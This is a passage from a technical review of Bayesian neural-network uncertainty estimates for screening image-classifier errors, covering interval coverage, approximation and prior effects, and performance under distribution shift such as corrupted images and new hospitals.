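Most of these comparisons used mutual information, variance or entropy. The Klagenfurt experiments are still the main direct tests of the overlap rule on images. Hirnschall tested interval width as an error score, but on simulated payments. *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems* (2023) measured the width and coverage of credible intervals for class probabilities. It used these measures to grade whole models rather than to flag individual images, and gave better grades for narrow intervals that contain the true value as often as they should.

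Poor results for mutual information need not apply to the overlap rule. In a two-class problem, mutual information has the same weakness as a width cutoff, because it flags a prediction with an interval from 0.80 to 0.99 before one with an interval from 0.45 to 0.55. If the draws are roughly bell-shaped, the first has nearly ten times as much mutual information as the second. The overlap rule flags the second prediction first because it also uses the interval's position. This makes it more like the highest averaged probability, and may well make it perform better than a pure measure of spread. A good result for the overlap rule would therefore not prove that the spread had helped.

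Calculating an area under the ROC curve for the overlap rule requires a score, but the rule gives only a yes-or-no flag. One option is to score each image by the lowest credible level at which the predicted class's interval overlaps another class's. A higher score means a more certain prediction. With 200 draws, however, many images have no overlap at any level. In the digit test with 250 units, the rule accepted 9,112 correct answers and five errors using 99.999% intervals. Most of these answers would have tied scores, whereas a softmax probability could still rank them.

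The published counts allow a rough estimate of the area for the interval rule. A single yes-or-no flag with catch rate c and false alarm rate f has an area of (1 + c − f)/2, counting ties as half. At the 95% level, this gives 0.91 for Steinbrener and colleagues' digits, 0.86 for the fruit and vegetables and 0.77 for CIFAR-10. Adding the 99% level raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 0.79. More levels would probably raise it further, so these figures probably understate the rule's performance. They also aren't comparable with the softmax areas above, because those come from different networks with different errors. Testing whether the intervals helped would require softmax scores from the same network on the same images.

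### When the extra computing is justified

Averaging is easier to justify than using intervals, and it takes less computation. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found that their average uncertainty values levelled off after 20 to 30 dropout passes, and *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports diminishing returns over the same range. Estimating the ends of a 95% interval takes hundreds of draws. Before using that many, an operator should check whether 30 would catch the same errors.

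Computing time is rarely an obstacle in a hospital. Mahbub and colleagues needed 39 minutes for 25,596 radiographs, or about 0.09 seconds per image. At that rate, 10,000 images take 15 minutes. If 7% of those 10,000 answers are wrong, each percentage point added to the catch rate finds seven more errors. If catching one error is worth ten reviews, catching seven is worth 70, far more than 15 minutes of computing. A car has a fraction of a second for each frame, so a method that needs many full passes must run them in parallel or be replaced by a single-pass method. Ensembles also multiply the computing needed for training and for every later update.

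Showing that the gain exists is harder. The operator can take labelled images not used in training and flag the same number with each score, based on how many the reviewers can handle. The scores to compare are the highest probability from the best ordinary network after temperature scaling, the highest averaged probability, and the average combined with the spread. Because each score is applied to the same images, only the errors that one score catches and another misses affect the comparison. If two scores disagree about 40 of 700 errors, a net gain of seven is little more than one standard error and could easily be chance.

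For images like the training data, the comparisons so far favour starting with the highest softmax probability. Full sampling or an ensemble is justified if it improves accuracy or catches clearly more errors on the labelled test images, and credible intervals are justified if they catch more errors than the averaged probability does. An exception is a network with random weights only in its last layer, where a thousand draws take so little computation that the operator can calculate the intervals anyway and use the labelled images to decide whether to keep them.

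## How far a stated 95% interval can be trusted

The "95%" attached to an interval is literally true only if the posterior distribution is exact and the model and prior are right. Real screening systems rely on approximate posterior distributions, priors chosen for convenience and imperfect labels, any of which can make an interval too narrow, too wide or centred on the wrong value.

### What a correct interval would contain

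The interval is meant to contain the true class probability for the image. For a photograph of a skin lesion, this is the share of melanomas among all lesions that would produce the same photograph. A biopsy reveals only whether this particular lesion is a melanoma, so a single result cannot refute a melanoma interval of, say, 0.38 to 0.95. If the biopsy finds a naevus, the interval may still be correct, because even with a true probability of 0.95, one in 20 such lesions would not be a melanoma.

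Interval coverage is how often intervals of a given credible level contain the true value. Researchers can't check it image by image, so they use several partial checks.

Stated 95% intervals can be checked in a simulation, where the researcher knows the true probabilities. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) describes this kind of check for scientific simulators, where approximate posteriors from neural networks have raised concerns about calibration. To check an image classifier the same way, the researcher draws one setting of the weights from the prior, treats the resulting network as the truth, and uses its class probabilities to assign random labels to the training images. A Bayesian classifier then learns from these labels, and the researcher counts how many of its intervals contain the known probabilities for new images. Over many repetitions, exact 95% intervals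 would contain them 95% of the time, because the true weights and a draw from the exact posterior follow the same distribution once the data are fixed. Lower coverage shows that the approximation is faulty. Coverage near 95% shows only that the method works when the prior is right, which the simulation guarantees but real data, such as images of skin lesions, do not.

Another check uses images that many people have labelled. CIFAR-10H, for example, provides about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 40 of 50 people label an image a cat and 10 label it a dog, researchers treat 0.8 and 0.2 as the true probabilities. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) used these labels, and radiologists' ratings of MRI scan quality, to test several methods that predict sets of probability distributions. It counted an image as covered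 only if the predicted set contained the whole distribution of human labels, and measured the set's size by the average width of its class intervals.

On CIFAR-10, coverage was low when an ensemble's set contained only mixtures of its members' outputs, because the members had all trained to high accuracy and gave similar answers. Coverage was much higher when the set was built by taking the lowest and highest probability for each class separately. This method admits extra distributions, which can mislead the overlap rule, but some of them match the human labels. In general, higher coverage requires wider intervals. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports the same trade-off for networks trained on ordinary single labels, which are what developers usually have.

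Coverage figures of this kind are not directly comparable with a credible level of 95%. If ten class intervals each contained the true value 95% of the time, independently, all ten would do so for only 60% of images. The human shares are also estimates, and with 50 labels, the estimate of a true share of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.04, so a narrow interval can contain the true share but miss the measured one. When all 50 people agree, the measured share is exactly 1, which a softmax probability can approach but not reach, so the tester has to allow some tolerance. Most importantly, people's labels may be wrong even when they all agree, for example if 50 dermatologists call a melanoma a naevus.

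The remaining check requires only one label per image but works only for groups of images. If every interval in a group is correct, the average true probability must lie between the average lower end and the average upper end. Suppose 1,000 accepted answers have lower ends averaging 0.97, but only 930 of them are correct. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so many of the intervals must be wrong. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the intervals are correct, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

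### Good calibration with wrong intervals

A classifier's averaged probabilities are calibrated if about 80% of the answers with a probability of about 0.80 are correct, and likewise at other values. The averages can be calibrated even if the intervals around them don't contain the true probabilities.

Take 1,000 images, each with an averaged probability of 0.80 and a 95% interval from 0.78 to 0.82:

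| Images | True probability that the answer is correct | Expected correct answers | Interval contains the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 475 | No |
| 500 | 0.65 | 325 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.80 on average | 800 | Never |

A classifier's averaged probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even when its interval coverage is zero. This can happen when the classifier fails to distinguish easy images from hard ones, and its narrow intervals hide that failure. An interval from 0 to 1 for every image would always contain the true value but would be useless. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) also treats averaged predictions and coverage separately, giving a theoretical result for the averaged prediction and leaving the coverage of the predicted set to a separate analysis.

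Most comparisons of Bayesian methods report calibration, accuracy or the log probability of the correct labels, but these measures alone do not test whether a stated 95% interval can be trusted.

### Approximations that lose part of the spread

Variational inference tends to give too narrow a posterior distribution, a risk that Steinbrener and colleagues acknowledge in their review of earlier work. The cause is the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the mismatch over draws from the approximation q. This heavily penalises q for including weights that are implausible under the exact posterior, but barely penalises it for leaving out plausible ones.

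Suppose two weights each have a bell-shaped posterior with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best approximation that treats them as independent gives each a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44, so its 95% interval for either weight contains only 61% of that weight's exact posterior probability.

If a class score depends on the sum of the weights, the approximation gives the score 0.32 times the correct standard deviation, so the interval is too narrow. If the score depends on their difference, the standard deviation is 1.38 times the correct one, and the interval is too wide. Different images rely on different combinations of weights, so the same approximation can produce an interval that is too narrow for one image and too wide for another.

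Posch and Pilz tried to reduce this problem by letting neighbouring weights vary together, with one correlation per layer. Their method restricts this correlation to between −0.5 and 0.5 and leaves correlations between weights further apart at zero. On CIFAR-10, the fitted values in the three convolutional layers were −0.47, −0.49 and −0.41, close enough to the limit that stronger correlations might have fitted better.

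With dropout, the spread depends on a rate that the developer usually chooses by hand. Under the standard rescaling, a weight with the trained value m is 0 with probability r and m/(1 − r) otherwise, where r is the dropout rate. Its standard deviation is

|m| √(r / (1 − r))

which is 0.33|m| at a rate of 0.1 and |m| at a rate of 0.5. Choosing the higher rate triples the spread relative to the weight's size, although the data are the same. Adding training images does not reduce this relative spread either, whereas an exact posterior would usually narrow. One remedy is to learn the rate. *Combining Model and Parameter Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* fits a separate probability of including each weight, which gives the dropout rate a meaning within a Bayesian model.

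### A prior chosen for convenience

Bayes' theorem requires a prior over the weights, but few people have any prior belief about an individual weight in a convolutional network. Steinbrener and colleagues used normal distributions centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 for the weights of their digit network and 10 for its biases. They explained that they had no real prior information and only wanted to keep the values from diverging. Posch and Pilz gave the same reason for using a standard deviation of 1 on the same digits, so the fivefold difference between the weight priors does not reflect different knowledge about handwriting.

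How much the choice of prior matters depends on what the operator reads from the posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) varied the width of the prior and found that the averaged predictions changed fairly little. Every width they tried gave better results than an ordinary network. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, also defend simple bell-curve priors, citing several recent studies in which networks with such priors performed very well.

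The spread of the sampled probabilities may depend more on the prior than their average does. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior favours large weights, which produce extreme class probabilities. Nearly every sampled network may then be overconfident, but their average can still be reasonable because they disagree. The same study found CIFAR-10 images for which the probability of the true class swung between near 0 and near 1 across the sampled networks. A 95% interval for such an image could cover almost the whole range. A narrower prior could give a similar average with a much shorter interval, so the prior may affect which images are flagged even if it hardly affects accuracy.

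### The weakened prior term

The variational objective has one term for fitting the labels and another for staying close to the prior, and in theory their relative weight is fixed. Training did not work well at that weight in the Klagenfurt experiments, so the researchers reduced the prior term's weight by a factor of 100 on the digits and 10 on CIFAR-10.

For the digits, the objective became

−E_q[ln p(D | w)] + (1/100) KL(q ‖ prior)

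Multiplying the whole expression by 100 doesn't change which q minimises it:

−E_q[ln p(D | w)¹⁰⁰] + KL(q ‖ prior)

This is the ordinary objective for a data set in which every training image appears 100 times. The method therefore approximated the posterior distribution for six million digits, although it was trained on only 60,000.

Counting each observation more than once narrows a credible interval without adding any data. If a coin lands heads in six of ten tosses, a flat prior gives a 95% credible interval of 0.31 to 0.83 for the probability of heads. Counting each toss 100 times narrows it to 0.57 to 0.63. A rule that flags any interval containing 0.5 would flag the first and accept the second, although both come from the same ten tosses.

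In simple models with plenty of data, the posterior standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. A factor of 100 would then make intervals ten times too narrow, and a stated 95% interval would contain about 16% of the intended posterior. A factor of 10 would leave about 46%. These percentages are only a guide for neural networks, where many weights barely affect the training labels and the prior largely determines their spread. The τ of 0.76 in one layer of LeNet shows that the spread did not vanish in the Klagenfurt networks.

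Steinbrener and colleagues called the need to reduce the prior term "somewhat puzzling" but argued that it didn't matter, because they had no real prior information and the weights stayed small anyway. This is a reasonable defence of the averaged predictions, but it doesn't account for the term's other effect, which is to keep the posterior from collapsing. For a layer with K weights, the divergence contains −K ln τ, which falls as τ grows and so favours a wider spread, while fitting the labels generally favours a narrower one. Weakening the prior term therefore shifts the balance towards narrow intervals, even if the prior contains no information.

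Posch and Pilz gave a different reason for weakening the prior term. The gradients of the label-fitting term can shrink as they pass back through the layers, while those of the prior term do not, so Posch and Pilz described the change as equivalent to a lower learning rate for the prior term. But weakening one of two competing terms changes the solution that training converges to, while a lower learning rate normally changes only how fast it gets there.

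The reduction was probably far larger for the fruit and vegetable photographs, where Steinbrener and colleagues multiplied the prior term by 0.0000002. If the label-fitting part was an average over images, as is the default in their software, the theoretical factor for 1,952 training images would have been 1/1,952, or about 0.0005, which would make the prior term about 2,500 times too weak. With such a weak prior term, the starting values of τ, which the researchers also set by hand, may have influenced the final spread. Even on the digits, the τ for one layer's biases started at 0.1 and ended at 0.102.

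Adjusting the prior term is still common. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens include a factor β that controls its strength. Researchers used to think that good performance might require a sharpened, or "cold", posterior. Izmailov and colleagues traced this effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Using the standard posterior, they got better results than ordinary training did. Sommer and Rügamer report that later studies also attributed the effect to augmentation and to the way the model treats labels. A developer therefore has no general reason to expect a Bayesian network to need a weakened prior term, and anyone who uses one should publish the factor next to the credible level.

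### Comparisons with near-exact sampling

The most direct way to judge an approximation is to compare it with the exact posterior, or something close to it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle moving over the surface of the posterior density and records its position at intervals. Given unlimited time, the recorded positions are draws from the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a 20-layer ResNet with 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images, using 512 of Google's specialised processors. They kept 720 sampled networks, and the run took computation equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes it as the largest HMC experiment on a Bayesian neural network.

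The table compares the HMC average with methods that need less computation, using the CIFAR-10 test images. The last column gives the average share of probability that a method assigns to different classes than HMC does. HMC's own entry compares one of its three runs with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Same answer as HMC | Difference in class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
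| Sampling with small batches of data (best variant) | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Ensemble of 50 ordinary networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Variational inference that treats the weights as independent, as the 2020 Klagenfurt method does, was further from HMC than an ensemble was. Yet its averaged probabilities and the ensemble's were the best calibrated in the study, while HMC's were too cautious. Calibration is therefore a poor test of how closely a method matches the posterior.

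These figures compare averages, so they do not show how far the ends of the intervals differed. HMC was also an imperfect reference. A standard diagnostic, which compares the variation between runs with the variation within each run, found little difference for about 91% of the CIFAR-10 class probabilities. For the other 9%, the runs had not clearly reached the same distribution. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the published draws and found that the runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image.

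Sampling has since become much faster. According to Sommer and Rügamer, it now takes roughly as long as the initial training if each run starts from a well-trained network. In results they collected for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, sampling raised the typical probability of the correct CIFAR-10 label to 77%, from 74% with an ensemble (geometric means, calculated from the published log scores). For a vision transformer with 22 million weights, tested on a small subset of ImageNet, it rose from 37% to 46%, with no change in accuracy. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) also found that sampling, with 1,000 draws per run, outperformed the Laplace approximation and variational inference.

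This is good evidence for replacing the approximations of 2019 and 2020. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* likewise describes sampling as more faithful to the posterior than variational inference, though it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. But the image results that Sommer and Rügamer collected cover accuracy, log scores and calibration, which all assess the averaged probabilities and not the intervals around them. They also acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence in networks of this size. Running all the draws on new images can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running an ordinary network. An operator who needs only an average could discard most of the draws, but one who needs trustworthy interval ends would still need much of that computation.

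### Errors on which the networks agree

A confident error is a wrong answer that the screen doesn't flag. Some occur because the intervals are too narrow, and a better approximation would catch those errors. Others would remain even with a perfect sampler, because all the plausible networks learned from the same data.

Suppose nearly every melanoma in a training collection was photographed next to a ruler. A network can then classify the training images well by detecting rulers. The exact posterior would also include networks that ignore the ruler and use the shape of the lesion, and their differing predictions could widen the interval for a naevus photographed next to a ruler. But an approximation built around one trained solution will mostly produce networks that also rely on the ruler. Even separately trained networks may all rely on it, since it is the easiest pattern to learn.

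Wrong labels can also make an interval misleading, because the posterior is calculated as if every label were correct. If the doctors who labelled the images consistently mistook one rare type of melanoma for a naevus, more images labelled by the same doctors would make the networks more certain of the mistake. A narrow interval would then correctly describe how these doctors would label an image but be wrong about the disease.

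If an image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier trained only on melanoma, naevus and keratosis must divide the total among those three even when the photograph shows a tattoo. The sampled networks will not necessarily disagree about such an image.

The confident errors on handwritten digits varied. Steinbrener and colleagues printed all 14 from their test and judged that more than half of the images looked at least as much like the predicted digit as the true one. A human reviewer who saw only those images, at least eight in all, might well have made the same mistakes, so flagging them would have achieved little. The researchers considered the other predictions, at most six, plainly wrong and left the reasons for further study.

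The 14 confident errors do not prove that the intervals were wrong, either. The rule accepted 9,623 answers. If their true probabilities of being correct averaged 0.9985, we would expect about 14 errors. A high probability for "9" may be right for a digit that looks like a 9 but was meant as a 4, and a classifier that assigns it will sometimes be wrong. To test the intervals on these images, a researcher would need many people's readings of each digit.

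Raising the credible level catches a confident error only when at least a few of the sampled networks disagree with the rest. When Posch and Pilz raised it from 95% to 99% on CIFAR-10, 250 of their 403 confident errors remained. Nearly all the networks may have made the same mistake on many of these images.

### Using the interval only to rank images

Arguably, the overlap rule can be useful even if the stated 95% level is wrong. The operator wants to know which images to check, and intervals that are all too narrow may still give the right order for checking them.

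This is correct if the distortion is uniform. With two classes and roughly bell-shaped draws, an image's rank depends on the distance of its mean from 0.5, divided by its standard deviation. If an approximation makes every standard deviation ten times too small, every ratio becomes ten times larger and the order stays the same, so the operator can restore the original flags by changing the cutoff. The error catch rates from the Klagenfurt experiments also remain valid as counts, whatever the "95%" meant, because the researchers compared the flags with actual labels.

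The distortion isn't always uniform, however. If two images both have a mean of 0.65, with exact standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05, their ratios are 1.5 and 3, so the image with the larger spread should be flagged first. If the approximation makes the same errors as in the example with two correlated weights, it multiplies the larger spread by 0.32 and the smaller one by 1.38. The ratios become 4.7 and 2.2, which reverses the order, and changing the cutoff can't correct that.

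Better coverage doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. Löhr and colleagues widened their sets by admitting networks that fitted the training data less well, which generally raised coverage of the human label distributions. But when they used the resulting uncertainty to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.948 with the strictest setting to 0.582 with the loosest, because the wider sets made familiar images look uncertain too. This task was to recognise unfamiliar images, which is different from finding errors on familiar ones.

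Defending the intervals as a way to rank images justifies using them to flag likely errors, but it gives up the claim that a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true class probability. The credible level then has no fixed meaning, and the operator has to choose it using labelled images. The intervals also lose a supposed advantage over the highest softmax probability, which can rank images too and needs only one pass through the network.

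Levels from different networks are therefore not comparable. The Klagenfurt tests all used "95%" intervals, but the prior term was 100 times too weak for the digits, 10 times too weak for CIFAR-10 and perhaps 2,500 times too weak for the fruit and vegetables. Their false alarm rates differ partly because some images are harder to classify, and perhaps partly because of these settings. If a hospital retrained its classifier with a new dropout rate or a different weight on the prior term but kept the level at 95%, it could get a different number of flags and catch a different share of errors, even on the same images.

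## Images that differ from the training data

Most of the tests described so far used images from the same source as the training images. In use, images can differ from the training data because a lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a different scanner, or a car crosses into another country. Researchers call this distribution shift. Credible intervals ought to help, because epistemic uncertainty should grow when an image is unlike anything in the training data. The intervals would then widen, and the overlap rule would flag more images when the classifier makes more errors.

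Whether this happens depends partly on what has changed. Blur, noise or a new camera may degrade the image. The image may come from a new site or population, with different equipment, patients or streets. The mix of classes may change while the images of each class stay the same. Or the image may show a class of object that the classifier never learned.

### Agreement far from the training data

Sampled networks fit the same training images, so they predict largely similar probabilities for images like those. The training data doesn't force their predictions to match on other images, and the interval widens where they differ. But the networks share a design, a training procedure and often most of their weights, so they may extrapolate in the same way, leaving the interval narrow.

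Take two classes and an image that moves steadily away from the training data, for example by getting brighter. Most networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far enough out, the scores of such a network rise or fall in a straight line. If the predicted class leads the other by a score of st at distance t, its class probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−st))

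Each sampled network has its own slope s. The table gives the 95% interval for p when the slopes follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.

| Distance t | Standard deviation of the slopes 0.2 | Standard deviation of the slopes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.28 to 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.95 to 0.999 | 0.01 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

When the standard deviation is 1, about 16% of the networks have a negative slope. At a large distance, these networks give the other class a probability near 1, so the interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. When the standard deviation is 0.2, almost every slope is positive. The networks' scores still differ ten times as much at distance 10 as at distance 1, but the softmax turns them all into probabilities near 1, so the interval is very narrow. Far from the data, the interval stays wide only if the networks differ in which class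 they predict, not just in how strongly they predict it.

Networks with random weights only in the last layer have an additional weakness, because the fixed trunk passes the same features to every sampled last layer. If the trunk turns a blurred melanoma into features typical of a naevus, every sampled layer receives those features, and the interval is narrow.

Most experiments on distribution shift report averaged probabilities rather than intervals, but a very high average limits how wide the interval can be. Suppose the predicted class has a posterior predictive probability of 0.99. If its 95% interval extended below 0.60, at least 2.5% of the draws would be below 0.60, and the average would be below 0.99 even if every other draw were 1. By the same reasoning, no other class's interval can extend above 0.40. The intervals therefore can't overlap, and the overlap rule accepts the answer.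 At the 95% level, the rule accepts any answer with an average above 0.9875, so a wrong answer with such an average is always a confident error.

### Degraded images

Blur removes fine detail. If the sampled networks rely on different details, blur can make them disagree, which widens the interval. If the remaining coarse shape leads them all to the same wrong class, the interval stays narrow. Noise adds patterns that were not in the scene, and the networks may respond to them differently or in the same way.

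The best-known early comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). They applied 16 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured the average gap between the top class probability and the share of correct answers. The table gives the median and upper quartile of this calibration error across the corrupted test sets, in percentage points.

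| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Dropout, last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
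| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |

Ensembles performed best, and five members gave most of the benefit. The advantage of temperature scaling, which fits its constant on uncorrupted images, shrank as the corruption grew. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer methods were about as badly calibrated as one ordinary network. Wilson and colleagues got more favourable results for last-layer methods, but they used a different, linearised approximation, so the findings do not strictly conflict. Still, anyone who samples only the last layer should test the screen on degraded images before relying on it.

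A better approximation to the posterior distribution does not solve the problem either. The averaged predictions from HMC, the near-exact sampling method, were more accurate than one ordinary network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On the most heavily pixelated versions, however, they were correct for 44% of images, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced this kind of failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined.

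Their simplest example uses the MNIST digits, whose corner pixels are always black and so have the value 0:

1. During training, the network multiplies each corner pixel's weights by 0, so these weights have no effect on how well it fits the labels.
2. Their posterior distribution is therefore the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random values there.
3. If noise makes the corners brighter, those random weights start to affect the result.
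4. Ordinary training also penalises large weights, which pushes the unused ones towards zero, so an ordinary network ignores the corners.

If 100 corner pixels rise from 0 to 0.2 and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 1, the input to a unit changes by a random amount that differs between sampled networks and has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.2 × 1 = 2. In a convolutional network, weights are not tied to fixed pixels, but the same happens with patterns that never occur in small patches of the training images.

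Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy rather than interval width, but the mechanism suggests how the width would change. Draws from the exact posterior would tend to disagree about the noisy digit, which would widen the interval, although they also give worse answers. The members of an ensemble have all learned to ignore the corners, so noise there does not make them disagree. Dropout behaves similarly, because switching units on and off leaves a weight of zero unchanged. This agreement is harmless if the corners are irrelevant, but not if they contain a sign of disease absent from the training images. A prior with less spread in the directions where training images hardly vary brought the Bayesian networks' accuracy close to that of ensembles on many corruptions, though not on images with altered contrast.

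Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, tested whether uncertainty increases enough when images differ from the training data. For each image, they built a set of labels by adding the most probable classes until the total probability reached 95%, then counted how often the set contained the correct label. These sets come from averaged probabilities and are not credible intervals. On upright digits, dropout's sets averaged 1.06 labels and contained the correct one 99.9% of the time. On digits rotated by 15 to 180 degrees, they grew to 2.33 labels but contained the correct one only 55.2% of the time. With variational inference, the sets grew from 1.55 labels to 4.85 but contained the correct one only 71% of the time on the rotated digits. Part of this failure is due to the test, since a 6 turned upside down is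 a 9. On CIFAR-10 pictures shifted sideways, a milder change, dropout's sets still contained the correct label 97% of the time.

In a recent medical test, repeated dropout passes gave little protection. Hasan, Martuza and Alghamdi (2026), in *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 networks to sort microscope images into one benign class and three types of leukaemia. They tested the networks on 3,242 images from another collection, both unaltered and with four kinds of corruption at three strengths. The table compares a single pass through an ordinary softmax network with 20 dropout passes, with results averaged over the three strengths and five training runs. The error score is entropy for the single pass and mutual information for dropout.

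| Images | Correct, one pass | Correct, dropout | Calibration error, one pass | Calibration error, dropout | Area under the ROC curve, one pass | Area under the ROC curve, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Blur | 98.9% | 98.6% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| Brightness | 89.4% | 88.2% | 6.2 | 6.1 | 0.945 | 0.931 |
| Stain colour | 69.1% | 72.3% | 25.5 | 21.0 | 0.724 | 0.770 |
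| Noise | 43.2% | 47.1% | 50.0 | 44.2 | 0.783 | 0.734 |

Dropout detected errors better only when the stain colour changed. Five training runs were too few for any difference between the methods to reach the usual level of statistical significance. Dropout acted only on the input to the last layer, so all 20 passes used the same earlier layers.

A classifier can get many noisy images wrong while remaining confident. The single-pass network was right on 43% of the noisy images, with a calibration error of 50 points. If it was overconfident throughout, as seems likely, its top probability averaged about 93%. For the average to be that high, at least 65% of its answers must have had a probability above 0.80. Only 43% of all answers were correct, so more than a fifth of the images received a wrong answer with a probability above 0.80.

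Performance on ordinary validation images did not predict which networks would perform well on noisy ones. Hasan and colleagues compared two versions of a softmax network, saved during the same training run, that had both classified every validation image correctly. Under medium noise, the two versions differed by eight percentage points in accuracy and by 0.14 in area under the ROC curve.

### A new site or population

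When a classifier is used at a new hospital, the machines, the patients, the staff who position the patients and the doctors who assign the labels all change at once. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) write in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* that a good Bayesian classifier should be highly uncertain about an image that shows signs of disease missing from the training set or comes from a different device, and should refer it to an expert.

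One test trains a classifier on 35,126 retinal photographs from EyePACS, a collection that represents screening in the United States, then tests it on 2,929 photographs from India, which were taken with other equipment and are noticeably noisier. The test refers a chosen share of the images to an expert, starting with the most uncertain, and scores the classifier's answers on the rest. This share can be set to any value.

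Another of their tests trains the classifier only on eyes with at most moderate disease, then shows it severe cases. Many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of those in moderate disease, so the scores of all sampled networks may rise together, giving a narrow interval around the correct answer. But bleeding into the gel that fills the eye occurs only in advanced disease. Networks trained without examples of it might disagree, or they might all classify the eye as healthy and treat the dark area as a flaw in the photograph.

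A narrow interval is most dangerous when the networks have learned a cue specific to the old site, like the ruler beside the melanomas. All of them may keep using it at the new site, where it no longer indicates disease.

### Rankings that transfer and thresholds that do not

The parts of a screen for classifier errors can respond differently when the screen is used at a new hospital, as a November 2026 study of chest radiographs shows. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on images from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both models on other patients from that hospital, patients from Stanford Hospital and patients from two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each combination of a radiograph and a finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768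 decisions per model across the three sites, 86% of them at the NIH. They set a threshold for each finding on NIH validation images and used the same thresholds at every site.

The networks were still good at telling radiographs with a finding from those without it. DenseNet's area under the ROC curve, averaged over eight findings, fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. Averaged over ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the labels there were more accurate.

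The thresholds transferred much less well. DenseNet detected 42.4% of the radiographs with oedema at the NIH but 0.8%, or one of 121, at Stanford, although its area for oedema there was still 0.83. Its detection rate for enlarged hearts fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The vision transformer detected no oedema at Stanford, but its detection rate for collapsed lung tissue rose from 49.5% to 70.0%.

A model can rank images from a new hospital well and still misclassify them, because a threshold depends on the values of the class probabilities, not just their order. For example, if the threshold is 0.30, radiographs at the old hospital might get probabilities of around 0.35 with oedema and 0.03 without it. At the new hospital, the figures might be 0.06 and 0.005. The order is as good as before, but every case of oedema now falls below the threshold. A credible interval might not help. If the interval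 for a typical case of oedema runs from 0.03 to 0.12, it excludes 0.30, so the threshold-crossing rule accepts the wrong answer "no oedema".

Chapagai and colleagues used the margin, the distance between a network's score and its threshold, as a confidence score instead of testing credible intervals. The area under the ROC curve for separating correct positive answers from false ones was between 0.61 and 0.69 across both networks and all sites. For DenseNet it was 0.65 at the NIH, 0.61 at Stanford and 0.69 in Hanoi, so the margin ranked errors about as well at the two new sites as at the NIH, though never very well. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet's positive answers were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42%.

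Combining scores can make the transfer worse. The study also measured how strongly heatmaps of the pixels behind each answer were concentrated on the chest. At the NIH, answers with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for the other scores, but in Hanoi they were more often right. Adding this measure with the weight fitted at the NIH lowered DenseNet's area for detecting errors in Hanoi by 0.023. Similarly, if disagreement among the sampled networks predicts errors at one hospital but not at another, then κ, the weight on the spread in the combined rule, will be wrong at one hospital when fitted at the other.

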